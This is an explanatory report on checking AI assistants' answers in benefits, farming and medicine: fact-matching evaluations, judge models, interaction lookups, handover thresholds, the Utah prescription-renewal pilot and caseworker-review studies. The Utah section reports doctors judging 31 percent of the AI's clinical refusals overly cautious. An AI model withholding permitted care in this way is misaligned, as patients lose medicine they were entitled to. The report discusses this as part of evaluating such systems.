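Digital Green's test, DG-Eval, does compare answers with the expert facts, though the researchers ran it on test questions rather than on live replies. It splits the model's answer and the expert's answer into single facts, then uses an LLM to match them by meaning. Precision and F1 work as in the CitizenQuery test on GOV.UK questions, but recall counts how many of the expert's facts appear, so repeating one fact can't make up for omitting another:

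recall = expert facts found in the answer / all expert facts

Suppose the expert's answer has five facts about urea and the model's has four, three of which match. Recall is 3/5, precision is 3/4, and F1 is 0.67. Here too, an unmatched fact may still be true.

DG-Eval checks for contradictions separately, because a claim in the answer that matches no expert fact could be either a harmless addition or a dangerous error. If the expert fact gives 0.5 ml of an insecticide per litre of water and the answer gives 5 ml, the test flags a serious contradiction.

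| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, unmodified | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained on expert-reviewed answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o, unmodified | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o, trained on expert-reviewed answers | 51.1% | 52.2% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, trained on a larger, partly synthetic set | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, unmodified | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
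| Llama 3 8B, unmodified | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

Training on the expert answers nearly doubled recall for the two GPT models, but even the best model left out about four in ten expert facts. Precision alone is a poor measure of safety, since Llama reached 94.2 percent precision by including very few facts. More training data didn't always help, and GPT-4o Mini's recall fell to 23.6 percent, below the unmodified model's, when the researchers trained it on 62,000 examples that mixed expert and synthetic material.

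Agronomists preferred the trained GPT-4o Mini's answer for 203 of 308 questions. On 200 pesticide questions, DG-Eval found about six contradictions without training and stitching and about three with them, which is too few to establish a difference. The study used only old models and did not include a RAG system, so it can't show whether training on Golden Facts works better than giving a current model the right manual.

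Developers could adapt the contradiction test to check answers before they are sent. Software would compare each dose in a draft with the expert facts on the same product and crop, and hold back the answer if the two conflicted. The check would be weakest on unusual crops. If the collection had nothing about fomesafen on sesame, the spraying plan that killed the seedlings in Chuzhou would have passed.

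### Comparing the answer with its passages

If an assistant uses RAG, software can check its draft answer against the passages it retrieved. The software can split the draft into claims, find the most relevant passage for each, and use a model to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

An answer might tell the carer in the running example that she must provide 35 hours of care a week, that the earnings limit is £204 after deductions, and that her £210 is too much. If the search missed the passage on pension contributions, the check will probably pass all three claims, because it tests only what the answer says and the error is that the answer leaves out pension contributions.

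To catch omissions, the software has to start from the retrieved passages, for example by listing their conditions and looking for each one in the draft. This is like measuring DG-Eval's recall instead of its precision. The check would catch a draft that ignored a retrieved passage about pensions, but it can't help if the search never fetched that passage.

Splitting an answer into separate facts can also hide an error. One example in Singh and colleagues' prompts splits advice on urea into a total of 120 kg per hectare, two doses, and dates of 21 and 45 days after transplanting. An answer telling the farmer to apply 120 kg per hectare on each date could match all of these facts, but she would use twice as much urea as she should.

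*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to compare the whole answer with the retrieved documents and look only for contradictions. This was two to four times as fast as checking claim by claim. But an invented deadline passes if none of the documents mentions a deadline. For benefits and medicines, requiring the documents to support every claim seems safer, although the check will then reject more true statements.

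The researchers used their check in training, rewarding a model only when the check found no contradiction anywhere in its answer. The share of false claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell by 39.3 percent, while the number of correct claims barely changed. An imperfect check can evidently be useful for training, but the experiment did not measure how many wrong answers it would stop before they reached a user.

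The first steps in checking citations are simpler. Ordinary code can confirm that a link works and that the system retrieved the cited page, which stops invented sources. It also helps if the system draws on a vetted list of services. In Mo and colleagues' comparison, none of PeerCoPilot's links were bad, while 11 percent of an ordinary model's links were.

Deciding whether the cited passage supports the sentence is harder and takes a person or another model. Even a passage that supports the sentence may not apply to the user. For example, a page about Texas can support a sentence about Texas in an answer to someone in Georgia.

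### A second model as judge

Developers can also use a second LLM to judge, from the question and the draft, whether the answer is good enough to send. This check is more flexible than the others because it can flag an answer that is vague or doesn't address the question, or a reply about tablets that has no warning about the maximum dose.

A judge's usefulness depends on its detection rate, the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it flags. Studies often report only how well a judge agrees with people. Singh and colleagues cite 72 percent agreement for an earlier system that checks facts by web search, and Vals AI's judge agreed with SNAP experts on about 81 percent of criteria. These figures are weak evidence of safety. If 4 percent of answers are wrong, a judge that passes every answer will agree with the experts 96 percent of the time without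 catching any of the wrong ones.

Suppose that 400 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a judge has a detection rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. (These rates are invented.)

| | Flagged | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 280 | 120 |
| Right answers | 960 | 8,640 |

The judge cuts the error rate among sent answers from 4 percent to about 1.4 percent. But 77 percent of the answers it flags are right, so if the assistant blocks every flagged answer, 960 people will be denied good advice.

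Simpson and colleagues' tests suggest that it is hard to lower both kinds of error at once, although their models decided cases instead of judging answers. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected 7 applicants in the 68 spacecraft scenarios and wrongly accepted none. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to make the model consider each exemption separately. Wrong rejections fell to 4, but wrong acceptances rose to 20, and accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent.

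Asking the same model again would not have helped. The researchers ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten more times with the original prompt, and all 70 answers were wrong. By April the model got most of these scenarios right, although its name was the same and no new version had been announced. A judge's measured error rates may therefore no longer be accurate a month later.

Using a different model as judge helps less if both models learned the same mistake from the same web pages. In another test on 20 insurance scenarios, three of four setups using leading models failed on the same case. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have been biased towards answers from GPT-4o models when it scored their style.

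A second judge helps much less when it shares the first judge's errors. Suppose the example above had a second judge with the same detection rate. If the two judges make mistakes independently, both will miss 9 percent of the wrong answers, or 36 of the 400. But if 100 of the wrong answers come from an outdated page that both judges rely on, both will miss those 100 and about one other. The second judge would then catch only 19 of the 120 wrong answers that the first let through. Giving the second judge a separate, current source would probably help more than choosing a more capable model.

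### Looking up medicines and pesticides

A developer can use a database to check drafts for some dangers. Suppose a man who takes warfarin asks about a painkiller from the supermarket. Software has to convert the brand name to its ingredient, ibuprofen, and look up warfarin and ibuprofen in a list of drug interactions. The list includes a warning of serious bleeding for that pair, so the assistant holds back any draft that approves the combination. Ordinary code does the lookup and always gives the same result for the same pair.

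Most of the difficulty is in identifying the medicines correctly. If the man writes "my blood thinner", he could mean any of several drugs, so the assistant must ask which. A cold remedy may contain a painkiller that isn't mentioned in its brand name. The software must also search for every medicine he has mentioned, including those from earlier in the conversation.

For a pesticide lookup, the software must compare the crop, dose and days before harvest in the draft answer with the register, and check which kind of sprayer the farmer will use.

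A missing entry means different things in a pesticide register and in a list of drug interactions. The register lists permitted uses, so if it has no entry for fomesafen on sesame, the assistant should not recommend that use. The interaction list contains known dangers, so if it has no entry for a pair of medicines, they may be safe together, nobody may have studied the combination, or the software may have misread a name. Even when the lookup is correct, the assistant should not turn "no entry found" into "these are safe to take together", because the list does not establish that.

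Evidence from service directories suggests that lookups can help, as structured search did for the Kansas food pantries described earlier. In Mo and colleagues' comparison, peer providers had vetted 92 percent of the services PeerCoPilot recommended, compared with 48 percent of those an ordinary model recommended. But the benefit depended on how complete the database was. Experts rated PeerCoPilot's suggestions more useful than the ordinary model's in a scenario about health (4.5 against 4.1 out of 5) but less useful in one about housing (3.7 against 4.4), where its database had fewer entries. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two scenarios, and a directory is much easier to search than a list of interactions.

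### What these checks cannot repair

Each of these checks compares an answer with a reference, and fails when the reference is wrong. A rule engine built from the DWP's faulty guidance on irregular earnings would have contained the same mistake, and a citation check against that guidance would have approved the wrong answer. An assistant can catch such an error only if it also has a source that doesn't depend on the guidance, such as the regulations, and someone investigates when the two disagree.

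A check also can't use a fact the user never gave. Suppose the woman who lives with her brother earns $3,700 a month. Her household of four is over the gross income limit of $3,575, so the code finds it ineligible, the cited page supports that answer, and a judge agrees. But her brother is 61, which she didn't mention. According to Keller, a household with an elderly or disabled member only has to pass the net income test, and SNAP counts people as elderly from 60. After deductions, her income is $2,731, which is under the net limit of $2,750, so the household could get about $200 a month.

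She had no reason to mention her brother's age, but the developers knew it mattered, because the exemption is in the rules. They could have had the assistant ask for it. If it didn't ask, the assistant could have stated its assumption that nobody in the household is disabled or aged 60 or over, and she could have corrected it.

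## When the assistant should decline or hand over to a person

Some answers remain doubtful after every automatic check. The assistant can send such an answer anyway, decline to answer, or pass the question to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much a person's time costs.

### A threshold for handing over

The basic rule is to hand over when

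p × C > H

Here p is the probability that the answer is wrong, C is the average cost of a wrong answer, and H is the cost of a handover. In the invented Carer's Allowance example used earlier, a quarter of the people who got a wrong answer acted on it, and they lost £800 on average, so C is £200. If an adviser's time costs £5 per question, the assistant should hand over whenever p is above

5 / 200 = 2.5 percent

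The threshold for handing over to a person should depend on how much the user would lose from a wrong answer. If a carer would certainly act on a wrong answer of "no" and lose a year's allowance of £4,495, the assistant should hand over unless the chance of error is below about 1 in 900. If someone asks when an office opens and a wrong answer would cost her a £4 bus fare, the assistant should never hand over, because an adviser would cost more than the fare even if the answer were certain to be wrong.

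Advisers also make mistakes. If they get 1 percent of these questions wrong, a handover reduces the chance of error only by the difference between the assistant's error rate and theirs, so the threshold rises to 3.5 percent. H should also include whatever the person loses by waiting.

Declining to answer uses none of an adviser's time, but it can leave the user worse off than a handover would. She may phone a helpline and take longer to reach a person, or she may give up and go without the help a correct answer would have given her.

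### Calibrated confidence

To apply the rule, developers need an estimate of p for each answer, and the obvious source is the assistant's own confidence. Confidence is calibrated if 90 percent of the answers given 90 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose an assistant reports 98 percent confidence in a group of answers, but only 94 percent are right. It calculates an expected loss of £4 per answer, which is less than the £5 cost of a handover, so it sends them all to users, even though the true expected loss is £12 per answer and handing them over would have cost less.

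An assistant can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence is no help in finding its wrong answers. This happens when it is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence in every answer. High confidence is also hard to verify. If the true error rate is 2.5 percent, a developer who checks 200 answers expects to find five mistakes but could easily find two or eight.

In another invented example, an assistant gets 1,000 questions and its confidence is calibrated and informative. It has 99 percent confidence in 500 answers, 95 percent in 200, 80 percent in 200 and 55 percent in the other 100. A wrong answer costs £200, a handover costs £5, and the advisers are always right.

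| Answers the assistant sends itself | Number sent | Wrong answers sent | Error rate | Cost of mistakes and handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | £20,000 |
| Confidence of 80% or more | 900 | 55 | 6.1% | £11,500 |
| Confidence of 95% or more | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | £4,500 |
| Confidence of 99% | 500 | 5 | 1% | £3,500 |
| None | 0 | 0 | – | £5,000 |

The cheapest policy passes half of the questions to a person. The 2.5 percent error threshold for handing over applies to each question, so a cutoff of 95 percent confidence is too low, even though the average error rate at that cutoff is 2.1 percent. The 200 answers with 95 percent confidence include 10 mistakes, which cost £2,000, while handing over all 200 would cost £1,000.

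### Ways to detect doubt

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the evidence that this works is poor. In the painkiller test described earlier, models reported almost as much confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A developer can adjust for a model that is consistently somewhat overconfident, but no adjustment can separate right answers from wrong ones if both get the same confidence score.

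Software can also ask the model the same question several times and hand over to a person if the answers disagree. This should catch guesses, such as an invented deadline that changes each time. It misses mistakes that the model makes consistently, like the seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong in all 70 repeat attempts. It also multiplies the cost of every answer.

A RAG system can also use the similarity between the question and the passages it retrieved to decide when to decline or hand over. If no passage is similar, the collection probably doesn't cover the question. But a close match doesn't show that the search found everything the answer needs. The page on the earnings limit matches the carer's question very closely whether or not the search also finds the pension deduction.

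Finally, developers can list subjects that always go to a person, such as overdoses or mixtures of pesticides. A fixed list doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and an expert can read it in a few minutes. But it sends many easy questions to staff and misses any danger that nobody thought to list. Lists make most sense where a mistake could kill someone, because the threshold there is so low that no developer could collect enough checked answers to show the model's confidence is reliable at that level.

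### Questions the documents can't answer

An assistant that answers from documents should decline when those documents don't contain the answer. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, tested whether GPT-4o does this, using 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore. They used a model to break official material into single facts and write a question about each, then filtered out overlapping questions. Before asking each question, they removed the fact that answered it, so the right response was always to decline.

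| What GPT-4o received | Declined | At least partly right when it answered | Mostly wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone, basic prompt | 1.8% | 24.0% | 75 |
| The five closest remaining facts, basic prompt | 40.2% | 29.8% | 42 |
| All the remaining facts, strict prompt | 49.2% | 25.0% | 38 |
| The five closest remaining facts, strict prompt | 60.7% | 33.1% | 26 |

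The basic prompt told the model to cite its sources and to say when it found nothing relevant. The strict prompt told it to use only the facts supplied and to decline if they were not enough. Even with the strict prompt and the better search, GPT-4o answered about four questions in ten, and most of those answers were wrong. It declined most often on driving rules and less often on immigration and pensions, which are closer to benefit advice.

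Foo and colleagues also tested whether a Gemini model with web search could detect wrong answers. It classified 59 percent of the answers that were mostly wrong as factual, so a developer who used it to trigger handovers would miss more than half of the cases that needed one.

The newer models in the Open Data Institute's test also worked without documents, and they declined as rarely as GPT-4o did when it had only the question. Every question in *Know Or Not* called for a refusal, which is the study's main limitation. A program that declined everything would have scored 100 percent, so its results can't show how many good answers the strict prompt would have prevented.

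### Two government chatbots

GOV.UK Chat is designed to decline questions outside government guidance. In the first pilot, it also did not answer some people because their questions were ambiguous. The developers therefore let it ask clarifying questions, and by March 2026 it answered 88 percent of questions within its scope, according to the Government Digital Service. At the 90 percent accuracy reported in the same account, about 79 of every 100 such questions would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 no answer.

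These figures don't show whether the assistant declines the right questions. If most of its answers to the 12 declined questions would have been wrong, declining helped. If nearly all would have been right, the assistant turned people away unnecessarily and still sent 9 inaccurate answers. The team could find out by having experts mark the answers it would have given.

A clarifying question is often better than either declining or handing over, because it takes the user a few seconds and can remove the doubt. Asking "Do you pay into a pension?" would settle the carer's case. Clarifying questions don't help people whose problem lies in their own records, and some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see those records. At the time of the March report, GOV.UK Chat could not transfer them to an adviser. In the longer term, the team plans to connect people to the right department's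 staff within the same interface.

Singapore's government has been running a final test of its public-information chatbot, chat.gov.sg, since July 2026. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* reports that it answers in the country's four official languages and links to official sources. The agencies behind it say it does not replace helplines or officers, and that complicated or personal questions still need a real conversation. They hope the chatbot will give officers more time for those conversations.

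It is sensible to leave complicated questions to an officer, but someone has to decide which questions are complicated. Nearly every question about eligibility is personal, and people often can't tell that theirs is difficult. A carer who asks whether £210 a week is too much probably thinks her question is simple. If the chatbot relies on users to recognise hard questions, it will answer many that an officer should have handled.

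### What a good handover includes

A person taking over from the assistant needs to know what has already happened. In the carer's case, a useful summary would give her pay, pension contribution and hours of care, and state that the assistant found no rule on pensions. The handover should also include her original message, because if the assistant overlooked the pension, an adviser who sees only the summary will probably overlook it too.

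The user needs to know who will reply and when, and what to do until then. The safest advice depends on the question. A farmer waiting to hear about a mixture of chemicals should not spray. A woman worried about the side effects of her epilepsy tablets should usually keep taking them until she speaks to a pharmacist or doctor. The carer can wait a few days, since the DWP backdates claims, but someone close to an appeal deadline needs to know that she could lose the chance to appeal if she waits.

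A handover also needs a time limit. CataractBot, for example, brings in a second doctor after three hours. For chest pain or a possible overdose, even a few minutes is too long to wait, so the assistant should tell the person to call emergency services immediately.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing handovers in prescription renewals, where mistakes can cause physical harm. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system from Doctronic, a New York start-up, to renew a prescription that a licensed clinician wrote. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 medicines, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The system can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one or change a dose.

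The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her current medicine. The system checks a national database of prescriptions, then asks whether the medicine is working, what side effects she has had, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. It must pass the case to a doctor in any of these situations:

- the case is more complex than preset limits allow
- the information conflicts, for example because the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose
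- her condition suggests that the medicine may be causing complications
- she asks for a doctor, which she can do at any point
- the pharmacist has a concern about the renewal

According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a patient whose prescription the system finds ineligible can get a code for a free video consultation. But if the system can't match a patient to the prescription, the agreement provides only an email address for technical support.

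The fixed list determines much of what the assistant declines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

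According to the memorandum, the database the AI uses records what pharmacies have dispensed but does not reliably include test results, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. A patient who doesn't know her kidneys have begun to fail could answer every question honestly and get a renewal at a dose that is now too high, because nothing in the conversation would give the system a reason to hand her over to a person. The office considered requiring access to health records but recommended only encouraging it, partly because an estimated 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

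The proposal included stricter criteria for referring patients to a doctor if they take apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots. The system would ask about unusual bruising and other signs of bleeding, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. It would refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results on file, which seems to conflict with the claim that the list already excludes drugs needing routine tests.

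### What the Utah pilot has found

In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, doctors agreed 69 percent of the time and called the other 31 percent overly cautious.

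The system made mistakes both when it approved and when it held back, and by the doctors' first judgement it was wrong more often when it held back. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also relied on the information the AI had collected, so they could miss a problem it had not asked about.

The 91 percent figure is a better guide to renewals than the one Doctronic used at the launch. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. According to the agreement, that number measures how often the AI's treatment plans aligned with clinicians' in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of them.

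Doctronic says it can use the results to tune the system to approve more renewals. Some loosening may be justified, because a needless refusal can leave a patient without her medicine. But a looser threshold will probably also let through more bad renewals. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Yet each free consultation takes a doctor's time, and the share of requests the AI approves is one of the agreement's performance measures.

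About three months after the launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the state to suspend the pilot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes their view that licensed practitioners should oversee refills, and their complaint that nobody consulted them beforehand. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had told a March meeting that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

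The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot already operates safely because a doctor reviews every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board worried mainly about what the AI would do without such a review. In the second phase, doctors look at each renewal only after the system has issued it, and in the third they check a sample of 5 to 10 percent. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* reports that the company expects to move to fully automated refills soon.

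John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned that autonomous tools could miss important clinical details. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to judge whether the medicine caused it. Doctronic responds to such concerns by saying that routine renewals are lower-risk and that it has excluded the riskier drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a more favourable 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pilot "a measured step" with meaningful safeguards.

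The state has since made the second phase harder to reach. Originally, doctors had to review renewals for the first 250 patients in total. Now they must review 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and the office must approve the move. This is a clear improvement, but 250 is still a small number for the most dangerous drugs. As in the calculation for the sesame farmer's app, 250 renewals without harm would rule out only harm rates above about 1.2 percent. That may be good enough for hay fever tablets, but for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed, the assistant should hand over to a person at a far lower harm rate. The pilot's first term ends in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

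### When handover fails

A handover is useful only if someone is available to take it. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. For a patient who has no doctor, "ask your doctor" amounts to a refusal. Doctronic can offer its own doctors by video, but most consumer chatbots have no staff to pass a question to.

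Even when a service has advisers, its assistant can hand over more questions than they can answer. If the assistant passes on 50 questions a day and the advisers can answer 30, the queue grows by 20 a day. After ten working days, 200 people are waiting, and the last person in the queue will wait almost seven more working days.

Under the cheapest policy in the earlier example, the assistant handed over 500 of the 1,000 questions. Suppose the advisers can take only 300, and the other 200 people give up and ask a general chatbot, which gets 19 percent of these questions wrong, as the assistant would have. They get 38 wrong answers, and the total cost rises from £3,500 to £10,100. Handing over only the 300 most doubtful questions would have cost £4,500. So when staff are short, the assistant should hand over fewer questions and choose those with the highest p × C, rather than going by the order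 in which people asked.

Frequent handovers can also drive people away, even when there are enough staff. Someone who is told to contact an adviser after each of three simple questions may take the fourth to a general chatbot, which will almost certainly answer it. The official assistant's error rate could then appear to improve because people with hard questions no longer ask it.

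## How much error a human reviewer removes

A service with enough staff can have a person review every answer, as Caddy's supervisors do, instead of passing on only the doubtful ones. The reviewer will correct some wrong answers, but she may also change some right ones for the worse. The accuracy of what finally goes out is

final accuracy = (1 − e) × A + e × B

Here e is again the assistant's error rate. A is the reviewer's accuracy after a right suggestion, and B is her accuracy after a wrong one. If she approves everything, A is 1 and B is 0, and the error rate after review is still e.

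In a hypothetical example, an assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but makes 2 percent of its right answers wrong. Final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 93.2 percent, so the error rate falls from 10 to 6.8 percent. If the reviewer instead makes 6 percent of the right answers wrong, final accuracy is 89.6 percent, slightly below the 90 percent achieved without a reviewer.

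Review improves on the assistant alone only if the reviewer corrects more answers than she spoils, that is, if e × B is greater than (1 − e) × (1 − A), where e is the assistant's error rate, B is the share of its errors she corrects, and A is the share of its right answers she leaves right. This gets harder as the assistant gets more accurate. With an error rate of 10 percent, a reviewer who corrects half the errors must spoil fewer than about one right answer in 18. With an error rate of 2 percent, she must spoil fewer than one in 98.

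### An experiment with caseworkers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured A and B for questions about SNAP in California. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations each answered 45 multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers decided in advance how many would be wrong, from none to 21 of the 45. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the suggestions, and SNAP experts helped choose the most plausible wrong ones.

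| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

The best suggestions added 27 points, and poor ones added 8. But these averages combine the gains from right suggestions with the losses from wrong ones. To separate the two, the researchers looked at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion to show. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the error rate above which caseworkers would do better without the assistant.

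| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion (A) | Wrong suggestion (B) | Assistant does harm if e is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 19% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 44% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 83% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 64% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75 to 30 percent. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, though these figures give 60 percent. This is clear over-reliance, because most of these caseworkers would have answered correctly without a suggestion. If an assistant were wrong on a quarter of the easy questions, caseworkers using it would score 71.5 percent, slightly below the 75 percent they score alone. The result comes from only four questions, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

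On hard questions, caseworkers working alone scored about as well as they would have by guessing. They had little accuracy to lose, so an assistant could be wrong most of the time and still help them.

Now suppose an assistant with an error rate of 10 percent answers 1,000 questions like these 35. Caseworkers who see its suggestions will get

0.90 × 72.9 + 0.10 × 18.5 ≈ 67.5 percent

of them right, or 675 questions. Alone, they would get 380 right. But if they simply copied every suggestion, they would get 900 right. They correct about 18 of the assistant's 100 errors and replace 244 of its right answers with wrong ones. With these values of A and B, having a caseworker review the assistant's answers would raise accuracy only if the assistant were wrong more than 59 percent of the time.

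That calculation is too pessimistic for a real service. The researchers asked caseworkers not to use outside tools, though nearly half of them normally search Google more than once a day. A supervisor with the policy manual open would probably reject fewer right answers and catch more wrong ones. The researchers also made the questions hard on purpose by basing them on mistakes that state agencies make, and caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work. Still, anyone who wants to put a caseworker between an assistant and a client should first find out whether the caseworker improves the answers.

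### Right suggestions that people ignored

Caseworkers scored only about 65 percent on the hard questions even when all 45 of the chatbot's suggestions were right. Gosciak and colleagues found that gains levelled off once the chatbot was more than about 80 percent accurate, which they call an "AI underreliance plateau". As chatbots improve, they consider unused good advice a bigger problem than over-reliance.

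The gap between the chatbot's accuracy and the caseworkers' is well established, but the levelling off is less certain. If A and B stay the same, the formula gives a straight line in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds about half a point to the caseworkers' score. The best chatbots were about 11 points more accurate than the middle group, so caseworkers should have gained about 6 points, but they gained 3. The middle group had only 17 people, and some accuracy levels had five, so chance could explain the difference.

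Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They agreed with suggestions at about the same rate whether the chatbot was good or poor, and those who had often agreed before tended to keep agreeing. More experienced caseworkers did not do much better. Simple advice such as "trust the tool more" is therefore risky, because people who follow it will accept more wrong suggestions as well as more right ones.

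The suggestions didn't save time, either. Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 seconds without.

### Nava's own chatbot

The experiment was inspired by a real chatbot that Nava built for caseworkers. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer from vetted policy documents, and links to its sources. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. About 65 percent used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use fell over time and varied a lot between sites.

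Nava says the chatbot is estimated to improve caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 percent. This estimate comes from the experiment, not the pilot, and seems to be a relative increase, since the average score rose 21 points, from 49 to 70 percent. The real chatbot's effect could be smaller, because more than half of the people who saw suggestions had a nearly perfect simulated chatbot, while Nava's own answered 85 percent of the experiment's multiple-choice questions correctly and 76 percent of a sample of open-ended versions. It could also be larger, because the simulated suggestions had no links to sources that might have helped caseworkers spot errors.

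### Drafting questions in Colorado

Reviewers can do better when they are experts and have the case in front of them. The reviewers in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) were eight adjudicators who decide unemployment claims for the state of Colorado.

A worker who quits may still qualify for benefits, depending on why she left. If she writes that the workplace was unsafe and her employer disagrees, the adjudicator has to send follow-up questions to one or both of them. Missing a question can add weeks of delay or lead to a wrong decision. The researchers built a tool in which one small language model suggests topics to ask about and another drafts the questions. The adjudicator then edits, deletes or adds questions.

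The trial used 200 old claims. Each adjudicator worked with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, starting with one or the other at random. The adjudicators produced 788 sets of questions in total. Staff from the state's quality team then compared sets written for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which was not statistically significant. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent as long editing the draft as they would have writing their own. When they sent follow-up questions, they asked an average of 4.3 with the tool and 3.8 without it. The quality team had no significant preference between the two.

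Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, so a department that relied on their opinions would probably have bought it.

The adjudicators improved the drafts. They sent only 22 percent unedited, and the quality team clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's own. They almost never discarded a draft and started again. Magesh and colleagues therefore see little sign of over-reliance or under-reliance. That is reasonable, but the trial didn't include deliberately bad drafts, so it can't show how many serious errors the adjudicators would have missed. The department also chose the participants, who worked without the usual backlog.

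The comparisons suggest that editing brought the model's drafts up to the standard of the adjudicators' own work, but no higher, and took about as long as writing from scratch. The tool may help weaker staff more. The quality team had rated the questions two adjudicators wrote without it below their colleagues'. Both said the tool often helped them think of new topics, and their questions were much better with it. Using the tool could make decisions depend less on who handles the claim, but two people are too few to be sure.

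### Three ways to combine people and AI

Whether the person or the AI sees a question first affects workload, delay and the kind of error that gets through. CataractBot answers first and doctors check afterwards, while ASHABot passes on only the questions it can't answer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which instead checks the work of clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi.

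| | CataractBot | ASHABot | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Assistant | Assistant | Clinician |
| What the second party sees | Every medical or logistical answer | Questions the assistant couldn't answer | The clinician's notes at each step |
| Workload | About 11 answers per expert per week | At least three replies per question | A first alert that clinicians had to read in 35–45% of visits |
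| Delay | 160 minutes on average | Until enough nurse-midwives reply | Feedback during the visit |
| Result | Experts marked 18% of answers wrong or incomplete | Staff saw 75 of 374 pilot questions | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |

### Doctors who check afterwards

CataractBot's experts took an average of 1.6 minutes to write a correction after marking an answer as wrong or incomplete, so nearly all of the 160 minutes was waiting time.

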